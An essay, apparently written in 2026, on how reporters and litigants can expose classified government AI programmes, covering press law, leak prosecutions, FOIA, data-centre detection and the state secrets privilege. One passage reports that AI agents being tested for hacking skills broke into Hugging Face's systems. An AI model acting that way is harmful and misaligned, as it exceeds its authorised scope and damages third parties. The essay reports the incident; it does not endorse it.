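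That leaves the general test from the Pentagon Papers case, and leaked weights might well meet it, because no later court order could get them back from foreign governments that had copied them. Judges might also give weights less protection than prose. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs, reasoning that computer code is speech but also does something when a machine runs it. But a newspaper would want the contract, the error rates and the legal memorandum rather than the weights, and those are much more like Ellsberg's documents.

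### When editors hold back

The government has a serious case for restraint. Officials may know that a harmless-looking detail would identify an informant or show an enemy which of its systems the Americans have entered, and an editor usually has no way of knowing this. The people who would suffer are often soldiers or agents who cannot speak for themselves. Sagar's complaint that nobody elects leakers was about insiders, but it also applies to editors.

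In practice, American editors often accept part of this argument. A reporter with a story based on secret information normally calls the agency before publication, officials say which details worry them, and the editor decides what to leave out. In 2005 the *Washington Post* revealed that the CIA was holding prisoners in secret jails abroad, but at the request of senior officials it did not name the eastern European countries involved. In 2013 it revealed the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme, but at first printed only a few of the 41 slides it had.

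Britain has a formal version of this practice. A committee of officials and media representatives issues standing notices on subjects such as military operations and intelligence work, and editors can ask its secretary for advice on a particular story. Editors do not have to follow the advice, but the Official Secrets Act can apply to journalists as well as officials.

Editors can also hold back too much. The *New York Times* held its story about warrantless wiretapping for more than a year after officials objected. In 1961 it toned down a report on the coming invasion of Cuba by CIA-trained exiles. President Kennedy later told one of its editors that printing more might have saved the country from a colossal mistake.

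An editor with a story about a secret AI model could report that the model's safeguards had failed and leave out the wording that defeated them. If officials asked the newspaper to withhold an error rate, saying an adversary could exploit it, the editor would find the request harder to judge. The editor would need technical advice, and most of the people qualified to give it would work for the government or the company that built the model.

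### Prosecuting the publisher

The Espionage Act's central provisions are not limited to government employees, and a newspaper that prints a secret defence document arguably breaks them. The Supreme Court's 1971 Pentagon Papers ruling let the *Times* keep publishing but gave it no immunity from prosecution. Justice White warned in that case that he would have no difficulty upholding convictions on facts that did not justify a ban on publication.

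In 1942, prosecutors came close to bringing charges over a *Chicago Tribune* report that the US Navy had known the make-up of the Japanese fleet before the Battle of Midway. The report implied that the Americans had broken a Japanese code. The Justice Department took the matter to a grand jury, but the navy would not explain the damage for fear of confirming the secret, and the jurors declined to indict. The same difficulty would arise with a classified AI model, because a prosecutor might have to describe what the model could do to prove that an article had done harm.

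The government went furthest against Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, which had published the documents that Chelsea Manning leaked. In 2019 it charged him with 17 counts under the Espionage Act, three of them for publication alone. He spent five years in a British prison resisting extradition, then pleaded guilty in June 2024 to a single count of conspiring to obtain and disclose defence information and was sentenced to time served. Common Dreams' *Judge Blocks Trump Admin From Searching Data Seized During Raid* quotes the *Washington Post*'s observation that the plea left the threat to journalists untested in court. The plea therefore set no binding precedent, but the prosecution showed that the government would bring such a case.

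A 1950 American law punishes anyone who "publishes" classified information about codes or communications intelligence, and it makes no exception for journalists. An article describing a model that the NSA used to sort intercepted messages would probably fall within it. The *Post* therefore slightly understated the legal risk when it wrote that no American law explicitly makes it a crime for a journalist to obtain or publish classified information.

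The Supreme Court ruled in *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) that a radio host could not be punished for broadcasting an illegally recorded telephone call, because he had no part in recording it and its subject was of public concern. But the call was about a teachers' pay dispute, and nobody knows whether the justices would extend the rule to military secrets.

### What former insiders may write

The government has much more control over people who once worked for it. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book in 1977 about the agency's conduct during the fall of Saigon. He had promised in writing to submit any such manuscript for review but did not. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained nothing classified. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court nevertheless held, by six to three and without hearing oral argument, that he must hand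 over everything he had earned from the book.

Later courts have left this system largely intact. Five former officials argued that the reviews were slow and arbitrary, but a federal appeals court rejected their challenge in 2021 and the Supreme Court declined to hear it the following year.

Contractors who work with the most sensitive intelligence sign a similar promise, which normally lasts for life. An engineer who had adapted a model for an intelligence agency would have to submit any memoir, article or even novel that touched on that intelligence for review before publication. Reviewers may remove only classified information, but she could spend months arguing over what is classified, and by then the agency might have replaced the model.

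### The reporter's privilege

Many reporters promise to keep their sources' names secret, but the Constitution gives them little help in doing so. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled by five to four that reporters, like anyone else, must answer a grand jury's questions about crimes. Lewis Powell, whose vote decided the case, added that judges should weigh press freedom against the need for evidence case by case. Many lower courts relied on his opinion to recognise a limited privilege for reporters. Most states have also given reporters some protection, but Congress has never passed a federal law protecting them.

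The limited privilege gave James Risen, a *New York Times* reporter, little protection in a leak case. His 2006 book described a bungled CIA attempt to pass flawed nuclear plans to Iran, and prosecutors wanted him to name his source at the trial of Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer. The trial judge largely excused him, but in 2013 the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, known as the Fourth Circuit, overruled her and held that he had no privilege in a criminal case. The Supreme Court refused to intervene. Attorney General Eric Holder then decided not to force Risen to name his source. A jury still convicted Sterling in 2015, largely on records showing when he and Risen had phoned and emailed each other.

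The Fourth Circuit's ruling matters especially because the court covers Virginia and Maryland, where the Pentagon, the CIA and the NSA are based. Sterling's conviction suggests that a reporter's silence may no longer protect a source if the government can get records of whom the reporter contacted.

In 2021 Attorney General Merrick Garland barred Justice Department prosecutors from seizing reporters' records in most leak investigations, and the next year he made the policy a formal regulation. His successor, Pam Bondi, withdrew those limits in April 2025. Her rules let prosecutors use subpoenas, court orders and search warrants against journalists, but still require them to try other sources of information first.

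### The search of a reporter's home

On 14 January 2026 federal agents searched the Virginia home of Hannah Natanson, who covered the federal workforce for the *Washington Post*. They were investigating Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a Pentagon contractor accused of taking classified printouts home. The agents took a phone, two laptops, a recorder, a portable hard drive and a smartwatch (Los Angeles Times, *Judge bars government from ‘wholesale’ search of Washington Post reporter’s seized devices*, 2026). Natanson was not under investigation (Cole, *Judge bars Justice Department from searching through devices*, 2026). Perez-Lugones has pleaded not guilty to five counts of sending her defence information and one of keeping it.

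William Porter, the magistrate judge who had approved the search, soon told the government to preserve the devices without reading them. On 24 February he ruled that the court would search them itself. Officials had grounds to look for only a small part of the material, and he held that letting them go through everything would amount to an "unlawful general warrant". The Justice Department had offered to use a "filter team", a separate group of its own staff who would remove material the investigators should not see. Porter did not think the government could be trusted to protect the newspaper's material.

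He also complained that prosecutors had not told him about the Privacy Protection Act of 1980. The act prohibits most searches for journalists' unpublished work, as RCFP's *Judge rejects DOJ request to search Washington Post reporter’s electronic devices* explains. (RCFP is the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which filed a brief on Natanson's side.)

Porter ruled only partly in the newspaper's favour. He refused to return the devices immediately because they might hold top-secret material that needed protection first, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks DOJ from searching Washington Post reporter's phone and laptop*. The government could keep what the warrant covered and would have to give back the rest.

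The Justice Department appealed to a district judge, Anthony Trenga, and argued that carrying out searches is the executive's job and that reporters deserve no special treatment. The Spokesman-Review's *DOJ presses for its own search of Post reporter’s phone, laptops* reports that when Trenga heard the case in April, he seemed sceptical that Porter's plan would hamper the prosecution. He promised a decision shortly, but none seems to have been reported. Prosecutors also admitted that they could not get into Natanson's phone without the PIN, which by then was protecting her sources at least as well as the court order was.

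### Subpoenas and a professional network's records

In July 2026 prosecutors subpoenaed three *New York Times* reporters to testify about their sources for articles on security weaknesses in the new presidential aircraft, a gift from Qatar. The subpoenas arrived two days after the first article, and FBI agents delivered some to the reporters' homes (Stelter and Giraldo, 2026, *Trump’s DOJ says it will withdraw subpoenas targeting NY Times reporters*). Prosecutors also sought the telephone records of several of the paper's journalists and some of their relatives.

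At a hearing on 23 July, Judge Arun Subramanian told the government that subpoenas to journalists must be "the last step". The government withdrew its demands for testimony, and AP's *Government withdraws subpoenas of 3 reporters for The New York Times* (2026) reports that it had recently dropped similar demands on reporters at the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. But a Justice Department spokesperson told Stelter and Giraldo that the investigation was continuing. The judge relied partly on the department's regulations, which a future attorney general could rewrite.

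The most important ruling so far came from the Fourth Circuit on 10 November. After a news organisation reported on a top-secret military operation abroad, prosecutors obtained one order for LinkedIn's records on its journalists and another forbidding LinkedIn to tell them. The first order covered 18 months of metadata, which shows who contacted whom and when. The journalists had published nearly 1,000 stories in that time, and fewer than 5% appeared related to the leak, according to TheWrap's *Appeals Court Rebukes Trump DOJ Over Demand for Journalists' LinkedIn Records*.

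The three judges unanimously held that the demand was far too broad and sent it back to the lower court to narrow. They also told that court to reconsider the gag, and said LinkedIn should be able to inform one government-vetted lawyer for the news organisation unless prosecutors could justify continued silence. But the judges refused to throw the order out, as Boston 25 News' *Appeals court limits order for LinkedIn to disclose journalists' communications* reports, and they said the government deserved "considerable latitude" in pursuing the leak. The headline of Tameez (2026), *A federal appeals court blocks the DOJ from searching journalists' records*, therefore overstates the press's victory.

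A narrower order protects a reporter's unrelated sources, but it may do nothing for the one the government is looking for. This particularly affects anyone who leaks from a classified AI programme. If only 50 people know about a model, investigators need only compare a few weeks of a reporter's contacts with the list of people who had access. The journalists in the LinkedIn case also depended on a company willing to go to court for them.

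### The Pentagon's press rules

The Pentagon has also tried to control how reporters talk to its staff. In autumn 2025 it told correspondents that they could lose their credentials if they solicited information that officials had not authorised for release, even if it was unclassified. More than 30 news organisations refused to sign the new terms, including Fox News, where Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used to work. Dozens of journalists handed in their badges on 15 October. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), which campaigns for free speech, gives this history from the press's side in *Pete Hegseth wants the Pentagon press corps on a leash*.

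The *New York Times* sued over the policy, and on 20 March 2026 Judge Paul Friedman ruled that it violated the First Amendment and the right to due process. He found that officials had meant it to discourage unfavourable coverage. Three days later the Pentagon issued new rules that moved reporters to an outside annex and required an escort whenever they entered the building. The rules also forbade reporters to induce or request unauthorised disclosures, and treated a promise of confidentiality as possible evidence that they had done so. In April Friedman blocked parts of the new rules too.

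The escort requirement has survived so far. ABC News' *Judge orders Pentagon to lift policy that NYT journalists be accompanied* (2026) reported on 1 July that a federal judge had ordered the Pentagon to drop it for New York Times journalists. On 16 July an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to keep it in force during the litigation, according to CBS News' *Appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for reporters* (2026). *Media Escort Rule 'Wolf In Sheep's Clothing'* (Dreid, 2026) reports that when the court heard further argument on 16 November, one judge told the government's lawyers that the Pentagon had "dressed this wolf up in sheep's clothing". The court does not appear to have ruled since.

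The Pentagon can reasonably restrict access to a building that holds secrets, and FIRE accepts that neutral security rules are lawful. Judges have been less deferential when they suspect that security is a pretext. In October Judge Timothy Kelly, whom President Trump had appointed, rejected the security argument for banning CNN, MS NOW and *Politico* from the White House after reading the president's complaints about their coverage, according to NPR's *CNN, MS NOW and Politico prevail against White House — for now* (2026).

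An official who would never call a reporter may still answer a question in a corridor, but probably not with an escort listening. Reporters have kept covering the military from outside the building. For AI programmes, they can also approach people at the companies that supply the models, although many of those people hold clearances and have signed the same secrecy agreements.

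## Reporting that does not depend on a leaker

Reporters can learn about a secret programme without persuading anyone with a clearance to talk. They can ask the government for records, look for the contracts and buildings it needs, or talk to staff at its suppliers and people it has harmed. The legal risk is much lower than with a leak of classified documents. But reporters who work this way mostly learn that a programme exists, how big it is or who supplies it, and much less often what it does.

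### Asking for the records

The Freedom of Information Act, which Congress passed in 1966, lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records and sue if the agency refuses. The first of its nine exemptions covers information that officials have properly classified. In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled that judges could not inspect classified records to check whether they were properly classified. Congress overrode that decision the next year. The new law let judges read disputed records in private and told them to decide the question afresh, with the burden of proof on the agency.

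Judges seldom use this power. According to *Defense and Deference* (Perlin, 2020), courts accept an agency's affidavit, a sworn statement by an official, if its reasons appear "logical" or "plausible". They also accept the "mosaic" argument, that an adversary could assemble harmless-looking scraps of information into something damaging. An agency could use that argument to withhold almost any fact about a model, including how many people use it. An older Department of Justice guide listed only one decision on classified records that had found that an agency had acted in bad faith, and the appeals court withdrew it on rehearing.

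Mart and Ginsburg (2014), in *[Dis-]Informing the People's Discretion*, found that requesters who sue for classified records almost always lose. Ginsburg confirmed a success rate of about 5 to 6% in an interview with the University of Chicago Law School. Perlin's figures for later years are similar. Of 106 rulings issued after 2009, courts upheld the agency in 84, overruled it in five, and asked for more information or put off the decision in the rest. Perlin also graded the government's affidavits from 0 to 3 without looking at the outcomes. Agencies won 76.2% of the time with clearly inadequate affidavits and 85.4% with clearly adequate ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

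Perlin concludes that most judges rubber-stamp the government's claims. She may be right, but only 21 affidavits received the lowest grade, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of affidavit quality. An agency may also be right to withhold a record even if it explains its reasons badly. Perlin left out cases in which the agency voluntarily released records during the lawsuit, though requesters can gain something this way without winning. In 1981 the *Washington Post* asked for documents on the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, and sued when the Pentagon withheld many of them. Seven years into the case, after an expert appointed by the court checked a sample, the Pentagon agreed to look again and released more papers, including the text of an Associated Press news report.

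A requester who can identify a particular document might do better with the executive branch's own review panel, which has overturned agencies far more often than judges have. But the panel can't review a record that is in litigation, so the requester has to choose between the panel and the courts.

### The ship that gave the Glomar response its name

In 1968 a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles sank about 1,560 miles north-west of Hawaii. The CIA had a salvage ship, the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, built to raise it. The businessman Howard Hughes helped, and his company posed as the ship's owner. Seymour Hersh of the *New York Times* learned of the operation, but the CIA persuaded his newspaper to hold the story, according to Unredacted's *Neither Confirm Nor Deny* (2014). Several news organisations published it in March 1975.

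Harriet Ann Phillippi, a journalist, then asked for the CIA's records of its attempts to keep the press quiet. The agency answered that it could neither confirm nor deny having any, because either answer would reveal whether it had been involved with the ship. Lawyers now call this a Glomar response.

The trial judge accepted the CIA's answer after reading two secret affidavits, but the federal appeals court in Washington reversed that ruling in *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976). Popular accounts of the case often leave out the reversal. The appeals court held, by two to one, that the CIA must first explain its refusal in public, in as much detail as possible, and let Phillippi challenge the explanation. A judge could consider secret evidence withheld from her only after that. The court did not decide whether the refusal was justified, and Phillippi had not argued that such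 refusals were always unlawful.

By then a tax dispute had already forced the government to disclose that it was the real owner of the ship, which Los Angeles County had tried to tax as private property. The appeals court could write openly about the CIA's project by the time of the second *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1981). Thirty years later, reporters found invoices and flight details for the CIA's secret transfers of prisoners in the file of a billing dispute between two aviation companies in New York. A subcontractor's lawsuit over unpaid bills could expose a classified AI programme in the same way.

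Agencies still use the Glomar response widely. In a 2025 D.C. Circuit case, six intelligence agencies had given it in reply to the same request, about surveillance of members of Congress. It would be well suited to a request about a model inside an unacknowledged special access programme. It would be harder to defend for the eight companies' agreements, because the Pentagon announced them. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit rejected the CIA's refusal to say whether it had records on drone strikes, because officials had already discussed the strikes in public. The CIA then admitted to having records but would not list or release them. The court upheld that position in 2016, so a requester can defeat a Glomar response and still receive no records.

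### Requests about military and intelligence AI

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the NSA in March 2024 for its recent studies and plans on AI. When it received nothing, it sued the following month, according to its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2024). It knew what to ask for because officials had publicly boasted of completing the documents. It also knew that the inspectors general of the NSA and the Pentagon had finished a joint report on the NSA's use of AI in October 2022, which neither had released even in redacted form, according to its request (2024). The ACLU's case page, last updated in May 2024, lists the suit as ongoing, and no ruling on the records appears to have followed.

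Another campaign group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, had more success against the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress set up in 2018. The commission claimed that the Freedom of Information Act did not apply to it. A federal judge ruled in December 2019 that it did, and in June 2020 that the commission also had to open its meetings to the public. *The Intercept* obtained contract papers through a lawsuit over the Pentagon's dealings with four AI companies. But nobody seems to have obtained a classified model's test results or usage logs through a freedom-of-information request.

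### Contracts, permits and satellite pictures

Some of the evidence is already public. American agencies publish most of their contracts in an online database, but not the classified ones. The main contract may reveal little even when public, because the interesting work is often subcontracted. In 2020 Tech Inquiry, a research group founded by the former Google scientist Jack Poulson, searched these records and found that Microsoft had held more than 5,000 subcontracts with the military and federal law enforcement since 2016, and Google more than 250. The entries typically listed a supplier, a sum and a vague description.

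The computers needed to train a frontier model from scratch are much harder to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI, at about 130 megawatts. That is enough for roughly 130,000 American homes. xAI trained its Grok 4 model on the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), Epoch AI forecast that the largest training run in 2027 could use the equivalent of 2.5 million.

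Epoch AI finds AI data centres through news reports, company statements and local permits, then checks them against satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: large cooling units outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. In the United States, diesel generators normally need an air-quality permit, and the application often lists their number and capacity.

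The cooling equipment also shows roughly how much computing is inside, since nearly all the electricity the chips use turns into heat. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, measured the fans at 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow given in a permit implied almost the same figure. Epoch then works out how much power the computers use and divides it by the power needed per chip to estimate the number of chips. It estimates that 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

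In early December 2026 Epoch estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Epoch says it often cannot tell who is using a data centre, and a classified customer could rent part of a commercial site without changing anything visible from above. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found in simulations that a power meter at a site could distinguish training from ordinary use, but a reporter is unlikely to be able to install one.

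Epoch argues that the popular comparison with the Manhattan Project is misleading because nobody could keep sites this large secret. Epoch is right about a data centre's location, but a government could still hide its purpose, and most of the Manhattan Project's workers did not know what that project was for. A government can also limit access to satellite images. During the American attack on Afghanistan in 2001, the Pentagon's mapping agency bought exclusive rights to one commercial satellite's images of the country.

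### Why smaller jobs leave almost no trace

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how quickly a site's outward signs fade as the site shrinks. The paper is about whether countries could enforce a treaty limiting AI, but a reporter faces the same physical problem.

| H100 chips or equivalent | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centres at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on such a small building | 335 to 1,325 |
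| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; everything fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Satellites can reportedly find most sites above 10 megawatts if nobody has tried to conceal them. The evidence for that threshold is thin. It comes from one researcher's image classifier, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may well do better than the classifier, but newspapers probably would not.

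Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller collection of data, can fit easily into the bottom row. A common rule of thumb puts the work at six operations for each weight in the model and each token, or word fragment, of text. Training a model with 70 billion weights on a billion tokens, perhaps 750 million words of intelligence reports, would therefore take

6 × 70 billion × 1 billion = 4.2 × 10^20 operations.

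An H100 manages about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, so 100 of them would finish in about three hours. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 took around 5 × 10^26 operations, more than a million times as many.

Satellite pictures could expose a secret attempt to build a frontier model from scratch, but the Pentagon is not known to be planning one. It could probably do the classified training it has discussed in a secure data centre that is already running, and an agency that only uses a finished model may not need any new equipment.

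### Suppliers and their staff

People at a technology company may know about a government customer without having seen anything classified. If they tell a reporter, they can lose their jobs for breaking a confidentiality agreement, but they are much less likely to be prosecuted under the Espionage Act.

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to sort through drone video with AI. It announced the project but not Google's part in it. The news site *Gizmodo* revealed Google's role in March 2018, after Google staff had begun arguing about it on an internal mailing list. About 4,000 employees signed a protest letter and around a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year, and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

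The Pentagon lost Google as a supplier for a few years because of the protest, but Maven carried on with other suppliers, and Palantir became the main one. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025 and was among the eight companies that agreed in May 2026 to put their AI on classified networks.

Reporters have also uncovered the secret training of a model, in Israel rather than the United States. In March 2025 the *Guardian* and the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* revealed that Unit 8200, Israel's military eavesdropping agency, had been building a language model from intercepted Palestinian calls and messages. Former security officials confirmed the project to them. But one of its technologists had already described it in a public talk at a conference in Tel Aviv, where he said the team had tried to gather all the Arabic text the state had ever held. The reporters could not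 establish whether the unit had used the model.

In August 2025 the same two outlets, with the Hebrew site *Local Call*, reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers in Europe. They relied on leaked Microsoft documents and on 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence, some of whom were presumably breaking Israeli secrecy rules. Microsoft had earlier commissioned a review, which found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the new report, the company hired outside lawyers to look again, and in September it cut off the unit's access to some cloud storage and AI services. It said its business records had supported parts of the reporting and that it had not read the customer's data.

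Unit 8200 had apparently prepared for this. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's European data centre within days of the August article. Intelligence sources told the paper that the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not comment. Microsoft kept its other business with the Israeli military.

Anthropic was in a weaker position when the *Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2026 that American forces had used Claude, through Palantir, in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Engadget noted that the military reportedly also used Claude in its attack on Iran, even after President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using the company's technology. The reports about Iran, which relied on unnamed sources, mentioned intelligence assessments and target selection. No published record shows what the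 model was asked or how much its answers mattered.

Anthropic would not discuss whether anyone had used Claude in a particular operation. Microsoft ran the servers its customer was using, so it could check its storage records and switch the service off. Anthropic could do neither on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic's limits on military use led to a lawsuit, and by September the Pentagon had moved most of its classified systems to other suppliers.

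### People a system harms

Some secret systems affect outsiders, who may notice. Between 11 and 13 July 2026 someone broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its own AI agents were probably responsible. These agents are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills. OpenAI published its findings in August in the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a research group that tests AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in the test had taken part in the attack.

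Hugging Face could reveal the break-in without anyone's permission because it was describing its own computers. But only OpenAI could connect the attack to a test that the public knew nothing about. An intelligence agency that made the same discovery about a classified model could keep quiet, and its staff might be committing a crime if they disclosed it.

The Stuxnet worm shows how long the second step can take when a state is responsible. A small security firm in Belarus found it in June 2010, after a customer in Iran complained that a computer kept restarting. Within months, independent researchers worked out that its target was almost certainly Iran's uranium centrifuges. The *New York Times* did not describe it as a joint American and Israeli operation until June 2012, and needed officials who were willing to talk to do so.

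Stuxnet left its code on the victims' computers for anyone to study. Most uses of a classified language model would leave no comparable evidence. Survivors of an air strike, for example, cannot tell from the wreckage whether a model chose the target.

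## Getting a secret programme before a judge

People who believe that a secret programme has harmed them can sue, and a judge can order officials to produce evidence that no reporter could obtain. But a plaintiff in an American federal court must first establish standing by showing that the defendant caused her a concrete injury that the court could remedy. If she does, the government can still invoke the state secrets privilege, its right to keep evidence out of a lawsuit because disclosure would harm national security. Both obstacles are hard to overcome when the proof of the injury is secret.

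### Proving that someone is listening

In 2008 Congress let intelligence agencies intercept the messages of foreigners abroad without naming each target to a judge. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which rules on intelligence surveillance mostly in secret, would approve only the general procedures. A group of lawyers, journalists and human rights organisations sued on the day the law was enacted, because they regularly spoke to the kind of people the agencies would want to monitor. One of them, the lawyer Scott McKay, said the government had already used an older law to intercept some 10,000 calls and 20,000 emails involving one of his clients.

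The plaintiffs lost by five votes to four in the Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and that theirs depended on five guesses. The government would have to target their contacts, use the 2008 law rather than one of its other powers, get the FISC's approval, succeed in intercepting the messages, and catch a conversation that included one of the plaintiffs. They had no evidence even for the first guess, because the agencies keep their choice of targets secret. They also argued that fear of surveillance had already harmed them by forcing them to travel for conversations they would otherwise have had by phone. Alito rejected this argument, agreeing with a lower-court judge that it would let people improve their chances in court "for the price of a plane ticket".

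Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought the interceptions were as likely as most future events that common sense predicts. The two justices were in effect calculating different probabilities. If each of Alito's five steps had an 80% chance, all five would happen only about a third of the time. But the plaintiffs made a great many calls. If each of 1,000 calls carried an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of interception, the agencies would have a 63% chance of intercepting at least one. Real calls are not independent, since an agency with no interest in a contact would ignore every call to that person. Even so, a relative of a Guantánamo prisoner is more likely than a random person to interest an agency.

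At the hearing someone suggested that the government could tell a judge privately whether it was intercepting the plaintiffs' messages. Alito rejected this in a footnote. He wrote that plaintiffs must prove their own standing, and that otherwise a terrorist could sue to find out whether he was a target, since he could infer the answer from whether the judge dismissed the case. This is a good argument about programmes that pick their targets individually, but a weaker one about a programme that copies everyone's messages, because a ruling would reveal nothing about any particular person.

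Alito denied that he was putting the 2008 law beyond the reach of the courts. A company that received an order could challenge it, and prosecutors who used the intercepted material would have to notify the defendant, who could then contest it. Later in 2013 the Justice Department conceded that its prosecutors had not been giving this notice as they should, and notified the first defendant that October.

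### How a leak can create a plaintiff

A little over three months after the Supreme Court's ruling of 26 February 2013, the *Guardian* published the order for Verizon's telephone records that Snowden had leaked. The order covered all of Verizon's customers, including the ACLU, which therefore no longer had to guess whether the NSA had its records. The ACLU sued within a week, and in 2015 a federal appeals court in New York held that it had standing. If the NSA had been choosing customers one by one, the ACLU would have learned that the programme existed but would still have had to guess whether its own records were included.

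The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, challenged Upstream, an NSA programme that collects messages from the internet's main cables. Its case relied on a document that officials released after the leak. Wikimedia argued that its traffic crossed every cable between the United States and other countries, that the NSA monitored at least one of those cables, and that it copied everything on any cable it monitored. A trial judge dismissed the case in 2015, an appeals court revived it in 2017, and the trial judge dismissed it again in 2019, according to a timeline by Georgetown University's Free Speech Project.

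Neither side's expert could say in court how Upstream worked. The government's expert had no access to classified information and testified only that the NSA could "in theory" filter out Wikimedia's traffic before copying the rest. Wikimedia's expert thought the NSA had most likely used a simpler method that copied everything, such as an optical splitter, which diverts part of the light in a cable.

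In *Wikimedia Foundation v. National Security Agency* (2021), the Fourth Circuit decided standing largely on one sentence from a 2011 FISC opinion that officials declassified in August 2013. In that sentence, the FISC recorded the government's concession that the NSA "will acquire" a certain kind of message if it crosses an international link that the NSA monitors. Judges Albert Diaz and Diana Motz thought a jury could reasonably conclude from this that the NSA monitored such a link and copied everything on it. The government objected that the meaning of "international Internet link" was classified. Diaz replied that the phrase might conceivably be code for something else, but that its ordinary meaning was good enough.

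Wikimedia produced enough evidence of an injury to avoid losing on standing, but it lost the case because of the state secrets privilege.

### The state secrets privilege

The modern state secrets privilege comes from the Supreme Court's *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). In October 1948 a B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment. Nine men died, including three civilian observers, whose widows sued and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused to show the report even to the trial judge, so he treated its negligence as proven. The Supreme Court reversed his ruling by six votes to three, also without reading the report. The majority pointed out that the widows could question the surviving crew instead. The widows later settled for about three-quarters of what the trial judge had awarded.

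Under *Reynolds*, only the head of the department that controls the information can claim the privilege, and must do so formally after personally considering the matter. In Wikimedia's case Dan Coats, then the director of national intelligence, claimed it over seven categories of information, including who was under surveillance and how and where Upstream operated. Donohue's *The Shadow of State Secrets* describes a policy, introduced by the attorney general in September 2009, that added a Justice Department committee to review such claims. The policy also forbids officials to use the privilege to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. If a valid claim would end a case that credibly alleges wrongdoing, the department is supposed to refer the allegations to an inspector general.

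The judge then decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that disclosure would expose something that ought to stay secret. The more a plaintiff needs the evidence, the harder the judge should look at the government's reasons. The judge may read the evidence in camera, meaning privately and without showing it to the plaintiff, but in many cases the official's written explanation is enough. But once the judge is satisfied that the evidence contains state secrets, the Fourth Circuit explained, even the most compelling need cannot overcome the privilege.

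A successful claim removes the evidence from the case altogether. If both sides can still argue fairly without it, the case goes on, as it did for the widows. Otherwise the judge dismisses the case. The Fourth Circuit allows dismissal when the plaintiff cannot prove her claim without the secret evidence, when the defendant cannot properly defend itself without it, or when any trial would carry an unjustifiable risk of disclosure.

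Diaz thought Wikimedia's suit had to end because the government could not answer the accusation without revealing how and where it ran Upstream. He also refused to let a judge check privately whether the government had a real defence, writing that a judge may look at evidence to decide whether it is secret, but not afterwards. Motz objected that the government could now win by offering "far-fetched hypotheticals", and she wondered whether any case about electronic surveillance could reach a decision on its merits. The third judge, Allison Rushing, voted to end the case because she thought Wikimedia lacked standing after all. The ACLU, which represented Wikimedia, asked the Supreme Court to settle when judges may dismiss a case on secrecy grounds, but the justices declined to hear the case in 2023.

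### Suits that end before any evidence

Courts dismiss some cases before any argument over particular documents. During the Civil War, President Lincoln hired William Lloyd to spy in the Confederacy for $200 a month. Lloyd's estate later sued for unpaid wages, and the Supreme Court refused to hear the claim in *Totten v. United States* (1875 term). In *The State Secrets Privilege*, Elsea and Liu (2022) describe the rule as a limit on the courts' power to hear a suit whose subject is itself a state secret, if the suit would inevitably disclose it. Courts have applied *Totten* mainly to secret agreements to spy. A company that secretly agreed to supply a model for espionage might therefore be unable to sue for its fee.

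The five foreign men who sued in *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010) had made no agreement with anyone. They said that the CIA had flown them to secret prisons, where interrogators tortured them, and that Jeppesen, a Boeing subsidiary, had planned the flights. A federal appeals court in California dismissed the suit by six votes to five before Jeppesen had answered the complaint. The majority was willing to assume that the men could prove their whole case from public evidence, but held that Jeppesen could not defend itself without risking state secrets. A company that had supplied a classified model could escape a lawsuit in the same way, even if it had done what the plaintiffs alleged.

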